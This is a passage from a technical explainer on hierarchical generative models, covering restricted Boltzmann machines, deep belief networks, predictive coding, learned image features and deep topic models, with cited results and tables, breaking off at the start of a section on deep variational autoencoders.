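They also trained a separate network on each of the ten handwritten digits, using 700 small binary images per digit, and assigned each new image to the digit whose network described it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.7% for nearest-neighbour classification and 5.6% for a conventional network whose settings they had tuned on the test data. The ten networks needed an average of 33.8 bits per image, including the bits to identify the network used, compared with 59.0 for a code based only on how often each pixel is on. The algorithm evidently can learn a useful model despite using the wrong divergence.

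### Restricted Boltzmann machines and complementary priors

In 2006 Hinton and colleagues looked for a prior that would make the posterior simple, instead of approximating a complicated posterior. If observing the data makes two causes negatively correlated, a prior in which they are positively correlated by exactly the right amount will cancel the effect. Hinton and colleagues call this a complementary prior.

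A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has such a prior built in. It consists of one visible and one hidden layer, with symmetric connections between the layers and none within them. Its joint distribution is

$$p(x, z_1) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_j c_j z_{1,j} + \sum_{i,j} x_i w_{ij} z_{1,j}\Big),$$

where $b_i$ and $c_j$ are biases and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $a_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_{1,j}$ for the total input to visible unit $i$. The likelihood and the prior on the hidden layer are then

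$$p(x \mid z_1) = \prod_i \frac{e^{x_i a_i}}{1+e^{a_i}}, \qquad p(z_1) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\sum_j c_j z_{1,j}} \prod_i \left(1+e^{a_i}\right).$$

The denominators of the likelihood are what tie the causes together in an ordinary directed model, because each $a_i$ involves all the hidden units at once. The RBM's prior contains the same expressions as factors, so they cancel in the product. What remains splits into one factor per hidden unit, and the exact posterior is

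$$p(z_{1,j}=1 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(c_j + \sum_i w_{ij} x_i\Big).$$

The hidden units of an RBM are generally dependent before the data are known and independent afterward, the reverse of the situation in the clinic. A single upward pass therefore gives exact inference.

However, for the prior to cancel the competition between the earthquake and the truck, $p(\text{both}) \times p(\text{neither})$ would have to be about 120 million times $p(\text{earthquake only}) \times p(\text{truck only})$. Real earthquakes and trucks aren't that strongly correlated, so an RBM trained on jumping houses would have to learn other weights, and its hidden units would probably represent something other than the two causes.

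The RBM is also equivalent to a directed model with infinitely many layers. We can sample from an RBM by alternately updating all its hidden units given the visible ones and all its visible units given the hidden ones. If we draw each update as a new layer, we get an infinite stack in which every layer uses the same weights, transposed at alternate steps. The layers above $z_1$ together define its complementary prior.

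Maximum likelihood learning changes each weight in proportion to the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle x_i z_{1,j}\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_i z_{1,j}\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

The first average measures how often the two units are on together when the visible layer holds real data, and the second measures how often this happens when the model generates freely. Estimating the second average properly requires alternating between sampling the hidden and visible layers until the samples follow the model's distribution. Contrastive divergence, the usual shortcut, starts from a real example and stops after a few rounds.

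### The greedy bound

A deep belief network is a stack that begins with an RBM. Greedy training builds it in three steps:

1. Train an RBM on the data.
2. Freeze its weights, and use them from then on both to infer $q(z_1 \mid x)$ and to generate $x$ from $z_1$.
3. Infer $z_1$ for every training example, and train a second RBM on the results as though they were data.

The second RBM is trained on samples from the aggregated posterior $q(z_1)$, and it replaces the prior that the first RBM gave to $z_1$. The same procedure can then be repeated with $z_2$. If the first layer were instead trained as though there were no layers above it, its units would have an independent prior and explaining away would return.

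To see when the second RBM helps, recall from the last section that once $q(z_1 \mid x)$ and $p(x \mid z_1)$ are fixed, the prior affects the average ELBO only through $\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_1)\,\|\,p(z_1)\right)$. Step 2 fixes both, so replacing the old prior with a new one raises the average bound by

$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_1)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(z_1)\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_1)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(z_1)\right).$$

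Before the replacement, $q(z_1 \mid x)$ is the exact posterior, so the bound equals the log-probability. Afterwards, the log-probability is at least as high as the new bound, so the average log-probability of the data rises by at least $\Delta$.

A second RBM can raise the bound by at most the first KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the first RBM's prior. This can be much less than the total correlation of the units. For example, the pair of units from the last section agree in 90% of cases. If the first RBM's prior already makes them agree in 80% of cases, a second RBM can raise the bound by at most 0.053 bits, compared with 0.531 bits if the prior treated them as independent. If the first RBM models the data perfectly, a second RBM can't raise the bound at all, however strongly the first RBM's hidden units depend on one another.

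The guarantee holds only if the second RBM starts from the first one's prior on $z_1$ and its training follows the true likelihood. The first condition is easy to meet if all the layers are the same size, because the second RBM can then start with the same weights. Contrastive divergence doesn't meet the second condition. The guarantee also becomes weaker with each further layer, because once the prior on $z_1$ has changed, the frozen $q(z_1 \mid x)$ is no longer the exact posterior and the bound is no longer tight. Adding a third RBM can't lower the bound if the other conditions hold, but the log-probability itself can fall as long as it stays above the bound.

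### Results on handwritten digits

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Their network had 500 units in each of the first two hidden layers and 2,000 in the third, with about 1.7 million weights. The guarantee didn't apply to this network because its layers differed in size and were trained with contrastive divergence. Hinton and colleagues also gave the top RBM each training image's correct label as part of its input, and classified a new image by finding the label that best fitted its representation in the second hidden layer.

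Greedy training made 30 passes per layer through 44,000 of the images, took a few hours per layer, and gave a test error rate of 2.49%. Fine-tuning then adjusted all the layers together for 300 passes with the up-down algorithm, a variant of wake-sleep. Its upward pass works like the wake phase. Its downward pass starts from the representation of a real image and runs a few rounds of alternating sampling in the top RBM before generating downwards. The generated images therefore stay close to real ones, which also reduces mode averaging. The error fell to 1.39%, and to 1.25% after further training on all 60,000 images. The whole process took about a week.

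| Method, without knowledge of image geometry | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network, fine-tuned on all 60,000 images | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Best conventional neural networks | 1.5% |
| Deep belief network after greedy training only | 2.49% |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.8% |

The network's lead over the support vector machine, a standard classifier, is about 15 images out of 10,000. When Hinton and colleagues trained the network for six more weeks as a check, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range at least as large as the lead. Convolutional networks, which do use the geometry of images, had already reached 0.95%, and 0.4% when extra, artificially distorted images were added to their training data.

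The drop from 2.49% to 1.39% on the same 44,000 images is more informative about a hierarchical model. It suggests that the features the lower layers learned on their own were no longer the best ones once the upper layers were added. However, fine-tuning also gave every layer many more passes through the data, which may explain some of the drop. A low error rate also shows only that the representation as a whole separates the digits, which it can do without any single unit having a meaning.

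### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, the layers exchange messages while they interpret an input. Each layer sends down a prediction of the activity in the layer below, and the layer below sends back the prediction error. Rao and Ballard proposed a hierarchical version in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex. Their model had 20 units in the first layer and 32 in the second, and learned from patches of five natural images, according to *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities of the early visual system* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2021).

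Boutin and colleagues built a much larger version, with about 500,000 first-layer units, that also keeps most units inactive for any given image. Its units take values of zero or more instead of being on or off. The first layer tries to reconstruct the image as $D_1^\top z_1$, where $D_1$ is a learned dictionary of small image features, and the second layer predicts the first as $D_2^\top z_2$. For each image, the first layer looks for activity that minimises

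$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D_1^\top z_1\|^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}\|z_1 - D_2^\top z_2\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z_1\|_1.$$

The terms penalise errors in reconstructing the image, departures from the prediction above, and the total amount of activity. The number $k$ sets the strength of the feedback. The layer reduces this cost by repeating the update

$$z_1 \leftarrow T\Big(z_1 + \eta D_1\left(x - D_1^\top z_1\right) - k\eta\left(z_1 - D_2^\top z_2\right)\Big),$$

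where $\eta$ is a step size and $T$ subtracts $\eta\lambda_1$ from every value and sets any negative result to zero. The first correction moves $z_1$ towards activity that explains the image better, and the second moves it towards what the second layer predicts. The second layer follows the same rule with $z_1$ as its input and nothing above it. Once the activity settles, the algorithm adjusts the dictionaries to reduce the errors that remain.

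For example, suppose the image alone would set a unit to 1, the layer above predicts 0.2, and there is no penalty on activity. The value that best balances the two is $(1 + 0.2k)/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the strength of the feedback. This is 1 without feedback, 0.6 at $k=1$, and 0.36 at $k=4$.

Explaining away happens during these updates. All the first-layer units share the same reconstruction error, so when one unit accounts for part of the image, the others receive less input from that part. Unlike the Helmholtz machine and the RBM, the method finds only the most probable activity rather than a distribution over the alternatives. In the jumping house example, it could settle on the earthquake without showing that the truck was just as likely.

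### Measured effects of the top-down signal

Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, compared two otherwise identical two-layer networks, one with feedback ($k=1$) and one without. In the network without feedback, the second layer has no effect on the first, as in greedy training. They trained both networks on four sets of images, repeating each run seven times from different random starting points. The table gives the average change in squared error when feedback was present, across a range of sparsity settings for the first layer.

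| Images | First-layer error | Second-layer error |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | −2% | −65% |
| Chicago Face Database | +6% | −50% |
| MNIST (digits) | +7% | −42% |
| AT&T (faces) | −5% | −73% |

The total loss over both layers, including the sparsity penalties, was lower with feedback in every comparison Boutin and colleagues reported. On the Chicago faces it was 11% to 20% lower. This is roughly what we should expect, because the total includes the error between the layers, and only the network with feedback adjusts $z_1$ to reduce that error. Boutin and colleagues, however, were surprised that an extra constraint on the first layer lowered the total.

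With feedback, the first layer became much easier to predict, and it still reconstructed the images almost as well on two of the four sets and slightly better on the other two. There must therefore have been many ways to represent the same image about equally well, and feedback selected ones that the second layer could describe. The network with feedback also needed fewer updates to settle on a representation of each image. On the Chicago faces, its second-layer features were more general, and the least used of them was active with a probability of 0.30%, compared with 0.16% without feedback. However, the features were compared mostly by eye, and the experiments covered only two layers.

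In the 2021 experiments, Boutin and colleagues varied the feedback strength $k$ from 0 to 4 in a network already trained at $k=1$, which isolates the effect of feedback on inference. They measured the first layer's activity on natural images. Around units that responded strongly to an edge, activity further along the edge's line was 16% higher at $k=1$ than without feedback, and 25% higher at $k=4$. Activity at the centre fell by 28% at $k=1$ and 34% at $k=4$. Activity to either side of the line fell slightly at $k=1$ and $k=2$. Feedback thus strengthened the continuation of a contour relative to its surroundings, an effect that Boutin and colleagues compare with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

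They then added noise to the images without retraining the network, and measured how closely the first layer's reconstruction resembled the clean original, where 1 is a perfect match. The results at the highest noise level were as follows.

| | Noisy image itself | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Faces | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Strong feedback multiplied the score by two or slightly more, but the reconstructions remained very poor. On clean images, stronger feedback made the match slightly worse. Both results fit with feedback acting as a prior, which helps when the evidence is weak and otherwise pulls the representation away from the actual image. Boutin and colleagues suggest varying the strength of the feedback with image quality.

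These effects don't show that feedback makes a network better at any practical task. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the field, says it is still largely unknown how much top-down connections can improve the performance or robustness of artificial networks.

### Whether the layer above changes the layer below

An upper layer can either change what a lower layer represents or only describe what the lower layer already does. Adding a layer to the jumping-house example lets us compare the methods on this point. A roadworks unit above the causes makes both trucks and road signs more common, raising the truck's bias from −10 to −7. If the house jumps while a road sign is in view and roadworks are practically certain, the truck becomes about 20 times as likely as the earthquake, and its posterior probability rises from 50% to 95%.

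Greedy training fixes the first layer's response to this scene before the roadworks unit is added. The new unit can represent the fact that trucks and signs tend to occur together, which improves the model's fit to the data. But the upper layer only models the first layer's responses, so the truck unit responds exactly as before.

In wake-sleep, the influence comes through training. The sleep phase generates roadworks scenes, in which signs and trucks appear together, and this strengthens the recognition connections from the sign to the truck unit. The truck unit then responds to the sign directly, even though no signal travels downwards while the network interprets a scene. Up-down fine-tuning affects the lower layers of a deep belief network in the same way. Only its top two layers exchange signals during perception, a restriction that Hinton and colleagues list among the model's limitations.

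In predictive coding, the layer above influences the layer below during inference. The sign activates the roadworks unit, which raises the activity of the truck unit for that scene. The dictionaries learn from the resulting activity, so the layer above also affects which features the layer below learns.

Neither freezing the lower layer nor training the layers jointly is clearly better for finding interpretable features. A jointly trained encoder can recode the lower layer's units until they are independent, whereas a frozen layer leaves any remaining dependency for the layer above to model. But a frozen layer also can't replace its features with others that would make the hierarchy simpler. Joint inference allows this, but the lower layer may then fit the upper layer's prediction at the expense of the input. As $k$ grows large, $z_1$ approaches $D_2^\top z_2$ and the error between the layers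 vanishes, whatever $z_2$ represents. A small error between layers is therefore weak evidence that the upper units represent anything in the data, unless the lower layer still reconstructs the input well.

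## Features learned from images and from text

A small error between layers doesn't show that the upper units represent anything, so researchers have to inspect the units, which they have done mostly with photographs and documents. The studies in this section date from 2005 to 2017, and their networks are very small by today's standards. One model of newspaper articles has only 145 latent variables per article, few enough for a person to read them all.

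### Three kinds of hierarchy

When people say that a model has learned a hierarchy, they can mean any of three relations. One is between a part and a whole, such as a wheel and a bicycle. Another is between a kind and a broader category, such as poodles and dogs. The third is between things that often occur together, such as ambulances and hospitals, although neither is a part or a kind of the other.

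When an upper unit turns on, each relation implies a different pattern in the layer below. If the upper unit stands for a whole, nearly all its parts should turn on, in the right arrangement. If it stands for a general kind, exactly one of its special cases should turn on. If it stands for things that occur together, each should become more likely, and any number may turn on.

A factorised layer suits the last pattern best. Suppose an upper unit stands for "dog" and four lower units stand for four equally common breeds. Given one dog, each breed has a probability of 1/4, but the model draws each unit independently, so it generates exactly one breed in only 42% of cases, no breed in 32%, and two or more in 26%. Wholes are easier, because the model can make every part almost certain. For example, five parts that each turn on with probability 0.99 all appear in 95% of cases. But the parts must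 also fit together, and as the bicycle example showed, a factorised layer can ensure this only if the layer above specifies the details.

### From edges to corners

In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained a two-layer deep belief network on 100,000 natural image patches of 14 × 14 pixels. They wanted to compare its second layer with V2, the second area of the visual cortex. The network had 400 units in the first layer and 200 in the second, and they trained it greedily, one RBM at a time.

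Their change to the usual method was a penalty that keeps each unit off most of the time:

$$\lambda \sum_j \Big(\rho - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[z_{1,j} \mid x_n\right]\Big)^2.$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\rho$ is the target for how often a unit should be on, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target was 2% for the first layer and 5% for the second.

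The first-layer units learned edges, each with its own position and orientation. Most second-layer units connected strongly to only a few first-layer units. Some combined edges that lay along the same line, forming a contour, and others combined edges that met at a corner or junction.

A first-layer unit is easy to draw because it has one weight per pixel. A second-layer unit has no direct connection to the pixels, so Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had to construct a picture of it.

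 The usual method is to add up the pictures of the first-layer units, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\text{picture}_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\,\text{picture}_j.$$

This method always produces a picture made of edges, whatever the unit does. It also leaves out the unit's threshold, so the picture doesn't show whether the unit needs all the edges or responds just as well to one. If a unit has strong weights to two edges that happen to meet, its picture looks like a corner even if a single edge activates it.

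Lee, Ekanadham and Ng therefore also measured what the units responded to. Copying an experiment on macaque monkeys, they showed the network pairs of lines at many combinations of orientations and recorded the angle each unit responded to most strongly. They excluded units that responded most to random blurred patterns. Of the remaining units, 17% responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the neurons in the monkeys' V2. In a network trained without the sparsity penalty, only 2% did.

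The second layer's corners depend on the target setting as well as on the images. When Hu, Qi and Zhang trained the same kind of network with different targets, the pictures of the second-layer units looked much like those of the first layer at 2% and like corners at 4%.

Edges are parts of corners, and the network's structure favours this part-whole relation because its weights connect each upper unit to particular edges at fixed positions in the patch.

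### Patterns of variance

Karklin and Lewicki's hierarchical model of natural images, published in 2005, has a second layer that a weighted sum can't draw at all. The first layer describes an image patch as a sum of edge-like features, each with a coefficient that can be positive or negative. The second layer controls only how large these coefficients tend to be:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_{1,i} \mid z_2\right] = 0, \qquad \log s_i = \sum_j b_{ij}\, z_{2,j},$$

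where $s_i$ is the typical size of coefficient $i$. If $b_{ij}$ is 1, raising second-layer unit $j$ by 1 makes the coefficient about 2.7 times as large on average, but its sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative. The positive and negative cases cancel, so the average picture that the unit generates is a uniform grey. To see what the unit stands for, we have to plot which first-layer features it makes stronger or weaker.

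Such units coded properties like location, scale and texture. A patch of grass, for example, contains many strong edges of similar size, but their exact positions vary from one patch to the next. The model's hierarchy can represent that a group of edges tends to be strong at the same time, as Valpola's ladder network did with artificial data, but it can't represent how they are arranged.

### Object parts and whole objects

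A patch of 14 × 14 pixels is too small to show most objects. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to images of about 200 × 200 pixels. The network applies each learned feature at every position in the image, so it doesn't have to learn the same edge separately for each position.

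The network also includes pooling units, which summarise small blocks of positions. At most one feature-detecting unit in a block can be on, and the pooling unit is on exactly when one of them is. If $I_i$ is the total input to detecting unit $i$ from below, then

$$p(\text{unit } i \text{ on}) = \frac{e^{I_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad p(\text{all off}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{I_j}}.$$

A factorised layer can't represent this exclusive choice. The pooling unit stands for "an edge somewhere in this block", and each detecting unit stands for a special case, "an edge at this exact position". The rest of the network tends to represent parts and wholes, since an upper feature's weights specify where each lower feature should be relative to the others.

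Lee, Grosse and colleagues first trained two layers on natural scenes, with 24 features in the first layer and 100 in the second. As in the earlier network, the first layer learned edges, and many second-layer features responded to contours, corners and the boundaries of surfaces. Without a sparsity penalty, the first layer didn't learn oriented edges.

They then kept the first layer and trained new second and third layers, with 40 and 24 features, on photographs from Caltech-101, a collection sorted into 101 categories. Each network saw up to 100 images from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. Now the second layer learned parts of the object, and the third combined these into larger parts or whole objects.

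The test of feature specificity used the networks trained on faces, motorbikes and cars. It measured how well each single feature distinguished its network's own category from the other two. The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. If the categories are equally common, an uninformative feature scores about 0.33.

| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
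|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The upper layers are clearly more specific, but the choice of training images explains much of this. A network trained only on faces can build its upper features only from faces. Lee, Grosse and colleagues call the images unlabelled because nobody had marked where the objects were, but someone had sorted them by category. The second layer learned corners from natural scenes and object parts from sorted photographs, so the data mattered at least as much as the number of layers.

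Training a network on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes without category labels is a fairer test. The network's second layer learned some parts that were specific to one category and some that several shared. Its third-layer features were more specific, and a strongly active one left less uncertainty about the image's category than a strongly active lower-layer feature did. However, four categories of fairly uniform objects are much less varied than ordinary photographs.

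The features learned from natural scenes were also useful for recognising objects. With 30 training images for each of the 101 categories, a classifier that used only the first layer was right 60.5% of the time, and adding the second layer raised this to 65.4%. Like the error rates on handwritten digits, these accuracies measure the features only as a set.

Lee, Grosse and colleagues also tested whether the upper layers could fill in missing parts of an image. They blacked out the left half of face photographs and let the layers exchange signals for 20 rounds. The second layer then represented some of the hidden half, which it didn't do after a single upward pass. They showed selected examples and gave no overall score.

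### Parts that the model can reuse

*Hierarchical Compositional Feature Learning* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Liu and colleagues, 2016) argues that existing generative models don't learn letters from images of text, for two reasons. Some mix positive and negative weights, so that one feature can erase part of another, and some use inference methods that can't handle explaining away. The wake-sleep experiment with bars is consistent with the first reason, since its solution was readable only when the weights to the pixels had to be positive.

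Their hierarchical compositional network builds black-and-white images from three logical operations:

- AND places a feature's parts. A part appears if the feature is present and includes that part.
- OR merges parts that overlap. A pixel is on if any part turns it on.
- POOL makes an exclusive choice. If the unit above is on, exactly one of the $M$ units below turns on, each with probability $1/M$.

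The network uses POOL to shift each part slightly from its usual position, so two examples of the same letter needn't match exactly. It uses POOL again at the top, where a category such as "furniture" turns on exactly one template, perhaps a chair or a table. The model represents parts and special cases with different operations, whereas a factorised layer has to use the same kind of connection for both.

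Drawing a feature is also more reliable here because the picture of an upper feature shows what the model would generate from it, apart from the small shifts and some random noise.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues first tested a single layer on artificial images with obvious building blocks. They counted the bits needed to describe the features, their positions and the remaining errors, as a percentage of the bits needed for the image itself. For an image of text, the figure was 28% for the network and 84% for an earlier method, noisy-or component analysis. For an image of clean letters, the figures were 38% and 98%. Adding noise to the letters raised them to 73% and 102%, so the earlier method's description was longer than the image.

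In the two-layer test, each image combined a square or a circle with a diagonal line in one of two directions. After training on 100 unlabelled images, the network recovered the shapes, the lines and their four combinations almost exactly. It then assigned all but 60 of 10,000 new images to the right combination. The test was favourable because Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had given the network the same layers and settings as the process that generated the images.

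They had also grouped the four combinations into two categories, so that neither the shape nor the line alone determined the category. The network learned this grouping only when they supplied the labels. The images contained enough information to find the parts, but no information about which combinations were in the same category.

They trained a two-layer network on 40 real handwritten examples of each digit and compared it with a convolutional network. They chose the convolutional network's settings by its error on the clean test images, which gave it an advantage on those images.

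| Test images | Convolutional network, error | Compositional network, error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.53% | 11.15% |
| Noise | 39.28% | 20.69% |
| Added border | 17.78% | 16.97% |
| Patches | 16.27% | 14.52% |
| Grid | 82.69% | 68.52% |
| Line clutter | 55.77% | 37.22% |
| Deleted parts | 25.05% | 22.03% |

The compositional network did slightly worse on clean digits and better on every kind of altered image, as we'd hope from a model that detects parts. But it needed 17 hours and about 150 gigabytes of memory to learn from 400 small images.

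### From word counts to topics and super-topics

Topic models describe a document by how often each word occurs in it, ignoring word order. In *Deep Exponential Families*, Ranganath, Tang and colleagues (2014) built such models with up to three latent layers. They call the units in the first layer topics, in the second super-topics and in the third concepts.

The lowest step generates the count of each word $i$ from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts:

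$$x_i \sim \text{Poisson}\Big(\sum_k z_{1,k}\, w_{ki}\Big),$$

where $z_{1,k}$ is how active topic $k$ is in the document and $w_{ki}$ is the topic's weight for the word. For example, if a topic about courts has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for "judge", it contributes three expected occurrences of the word. If a topic about elections has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.4, and the expected count is 3.4.

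The next step generates the topics from the super-topics in a similar way. The mean activity of topic $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_{1,k} \mid z_2\right] = \sum_m z_{2,m}\, v_{mk},$$

where $v_{mk}$ is the weight from super-topic $m$ to topic $k$. If a super-topic has large weights for two topics, the two will tend to be active in the same documents. Once the super-topics are known, the topics are independent, so the layer is factorised. The third layer does the same for the super-topics.

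The model also has to specify how each unit's activity varies around its mean. Ranganath and colleagues compare a Poisson distribution with a sparse gamma distribution, which puts most of its probability near zero but occasionally produces large values. They fix the gamma distribution's shape parameter at 0.3, and the layer above changes only the mean.

If the layer above predicts a mean of 10, a Poisson unit has only a 0.05% chance of an activity of 1 or less, but a sparse gamma unit has a 39% chance. If a concept predicts three super-topics equally strongly, then with sparse gamma units, at least one of the three falls below a tenth of its mean while at least one other doesn't in about 71% of documents. A document can therefore express a concept through only some of its super-topics. This makes a sparse gamma unit more like a general kind with special cases, whereas a Poisson unit is more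 like a whole with parts. In both cases, the model draws the lower units independently, so it can't require exactly one of them to be active.

Ranganath and colleagues trained a sparse gamma model with 100 topics, 30 super-topics and 15 concepts on 166,000 articles from *The New York Times*. The part of the hierarchy they chose to show includes the concept "Government". Below it are three super-topics, for the judicial, legislative and executive branches, and each super-topic groups topics made up of related words.

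The model learned that words about courts and words about legislatures tend to occur in the same articles. It cannot represent the fact that courts and legislatures are parts of a government. Readers supply that from their own knowledge of how governments work.

### A hierarchy of religious topics

Zhou, Cong and Chen (2015), in *The Poisson Gamma Belief Network*, developed a related model in which the layer above controls the shape of the gamma distribution:

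$$z_l \sim \text{Gamma}\left(\Phi_{l+1}\, z_{l+1},\; 1/c_{l+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi_{l+1}$ contains the weights between the layers, none of them negative, and $1/c_{l+1}$ sets the scale. The larger the shape, the less a unit varies relative to its mean. The standard deviation is 183% of the mean when the shape is 0.3 but only 33% when it is 9. A strongly active upper unit therefore makes its lower units appear together quite reliably, which favours a hierarchy of things that occur together.

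The method also determines the width of each layer. It adds layers one at a time, removes unused units from the new layer, and retrains all the layers jointly.

*Gamma Belief Networks* (2015), a longer account of the same approach, applies a five-layer network to 11,269 messages from 20 internet discussion groups. The network kept 386, 63, 58, 54 and 51 units, from the first layer to the fifth. One unit in the top layer was about religion, and the links below it led to these topics:

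| Layer | Topics |
|---|---|
| 5 | Religion |
| 4 | Religion; objective morality |
| 3, under religion | Christianity; Islam |
| 2, under Christianity | God, Jesus and Christians; science, atheism and whether God exists |

Each topic's name is an interpretation of its twelve most probable words. For the third-layer topic on Christianity, for example, these include "god", "jesus", "bible" and "faith".

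Christianity and Islam are religions, but atheism is neither a part nor a kind of Christianity. It appears below Christianity because people in these groups argued about the two together. The model records only which topics occur together, so its hierarchy does not distinguish kinds of a topic from other subjects discussed alongside it.

The display left out 50 words that were common throughout the collection, such as "people" and "think". It showed a link only if its weight was more than three times the average weight of the upper unit's links to the units below. A lower threshold also showed links between a topic about medicine and topics about yeast infections and reactions to the food additive MSG.

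### Why upper topics look general

Zhou and colleagues also report that upper topics are more general than lower ones. In a network trained on papers from a machine-learning conference, one first-layer topic included the words "speech", "speaker", "acoustic", "vowel" and "phonetic", while one top-layer topic included "network", "units", "input", "learning" and "training".

Part of this result follows from the way they display the topics. To find the words for an upper topic, they multiply its weights by those of the layers below:

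$$\Phi_1 \Phi_2 \cdots \Phi_l.$$

This is the counterpart of drawing an upper visual unit as a weighted sum, and it's more accurate for these topics because the expected word counts in the model are a weighted sum. But the weights from each unit add up to 1, so an upper topic is an average of lower topics. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. For example, an equal mixture of a hockey topic and a baseball topic with no words in common has one bit more entropy than the two topics have on average. Upper topics would therefore look more general even if the weights between layers were random.

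Averages can also hide whether subjects appear together or as alternatives. In the discussion-group network, one top-layer topic combined ice hockey and baseball, but the word list alone doesn't show whether individual messages discussed both sports or only one. A more useful test is whether the combined topics make sense together. The religion example suggests that they often do, although not always in the way that the word "hierarchy" implies.

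### Models that require a tree

The networks described so far allow a topic to have several parents, but latent tree models such as CorEx allow only one. CorEx's trees also represent things that occur together. CorEx suited the personality questionnaire because each statement belonged mainly to one trait.

The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process arranges topics in a tree, and a document can use words from topics at every level. General words can then collect near the top and specialised words near the bottom, which favours a hierarchy of general kinds and special cases. A topic about encryption might belong under both computing and government, but a tree allows each topic only one parent, so the topic must go under one of them or appear twice.

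### How much depth improves prediction

The usual score for a topic model is its perplexity on words it wasn't given. A perplexity of 1,000 means predicting each word is as uncertain as a choice among 1,000 equally likely words, so lower is better. Ranganath and colleagues gave their models 10% of the words in each of 1,000 new documents and tested the models on the rest. They used two collections, articles from *The New York Times* and from the journal *Science*.

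| Type of unit and weights | NYT, 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | *Science*, 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse gamma, positive weights | 2525 | 2303 | 2251 | 1652 | 1539 | 1542 |
| Poisson, positive weights | – | 2288 | 2366 | – | 1523 | 1545 |
| Poisson, weights of either sign | 2590 | 2423 | 2416 | 1620 | 1560 | 1576 |
| On/off, weights of either sign | 2343 | 2653 | 2507 | 1633 | 1665 | 1653 |

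A second layer helps the gamma and Poisson models, but a third makes little difference or does harm. For sparse gamma units on *The New York Times*, the second layer lowers the total of about 11.3 bits per word by 0.13, and the third lowers it by another 0.03. Models with on/off units get worse when layers are added, and Ranganath and colleagues found them harder to train. Requiring the weights between layers to be positive makes features easier to read and also improves the Poisson models' predictions.

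*Deep Latent Dirichlet Allocation with Topic-Layer-Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Riemannian MCMC* (2017) gives the same comparison for Zhou and colleagues' model, trained with a faster method. The comparison includes the nested tree model and latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model, which has a single layer. These models were given 80% of the words in each test document, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

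| Model | 20 discussion groups | Reuters news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Dirichlet allocation, 128 topics | 893 | 1179 | 1059 |
| Nested tree of topics | 889 | 1041 | 932 |
| Gamma network, 128 units | 770 | 823 | 802 |
| Gamma network, 128 and 64 units | 758 | 817 | 787 |
| Gamma network, 128, 64 and 32 units | 757 | 815 | 786 |

On the discussion groups, the gamma network with one layer uses 0.21 fewer bits per word than latent Dirichlet allocation. A second layer reduces the figure by another 0.023 bits and a third by only 0.002, so most of the deep model's advantage doesn't come from its depth.

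Depth helped somewhat more with classification. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 20 groups a message came from, using only the activities of the first-layer topics. With up to 512 topics and a vocabulary of 2,000 words, its accuracy rose from 65.9% with a one-layer network to 69.2% with a five-layer network. The upper layers improved the first layer's description of each message. The topics also made the messages easier to interpret, but the same kind of classifier had slightly higher accuracy, 69.8%, when it used the word counts directly.

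The inference method also affects which depth looks best, since a layer may appear useless only because the method can't use it. Ranganath and colleagues used an approximate posterior that treats all the latent variables as independent, which ignores explaining away. *Hierarchical Variational Models* (2015) reports that Poisson models with several layers performed best on *Science* with a richer approximation, but not with the independent one.

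Better prediction doesn't prove that the upper layers have found any relations between topics, either. Zhou and colleagues consider an extreme case in which each upper unit connects to just one unit below, so that the upper layers group nothing at all. Extra layers can still improve the fit, because each one adds variability to how often a topic appears. Under simplifying assumptions, a network with $L$ layers multiplies the ratio of the variance of these counts to their mean by

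$$1 + (L-1)\,p,$$

where $p$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. If $p$ is 0.5, five layers triple the ratio. Real documents do vary this much, since a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again, and a deep model can gain from this without learning a single super-topic.

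## Deep variational autoencoders and the layers they leave unused

Extra layers can improve a topic model's fit even if they don't group anything. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), which builds the layered model out of neural networks, some layers do even less and may carry no information about the input or only repeat what the layer above contains.

A VAE's decoder predicts each latent layer from the layer above, as well as the data from $z_1$. Most VAEs use Gaussian units. A network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each unit, and the model draws the unit's value as

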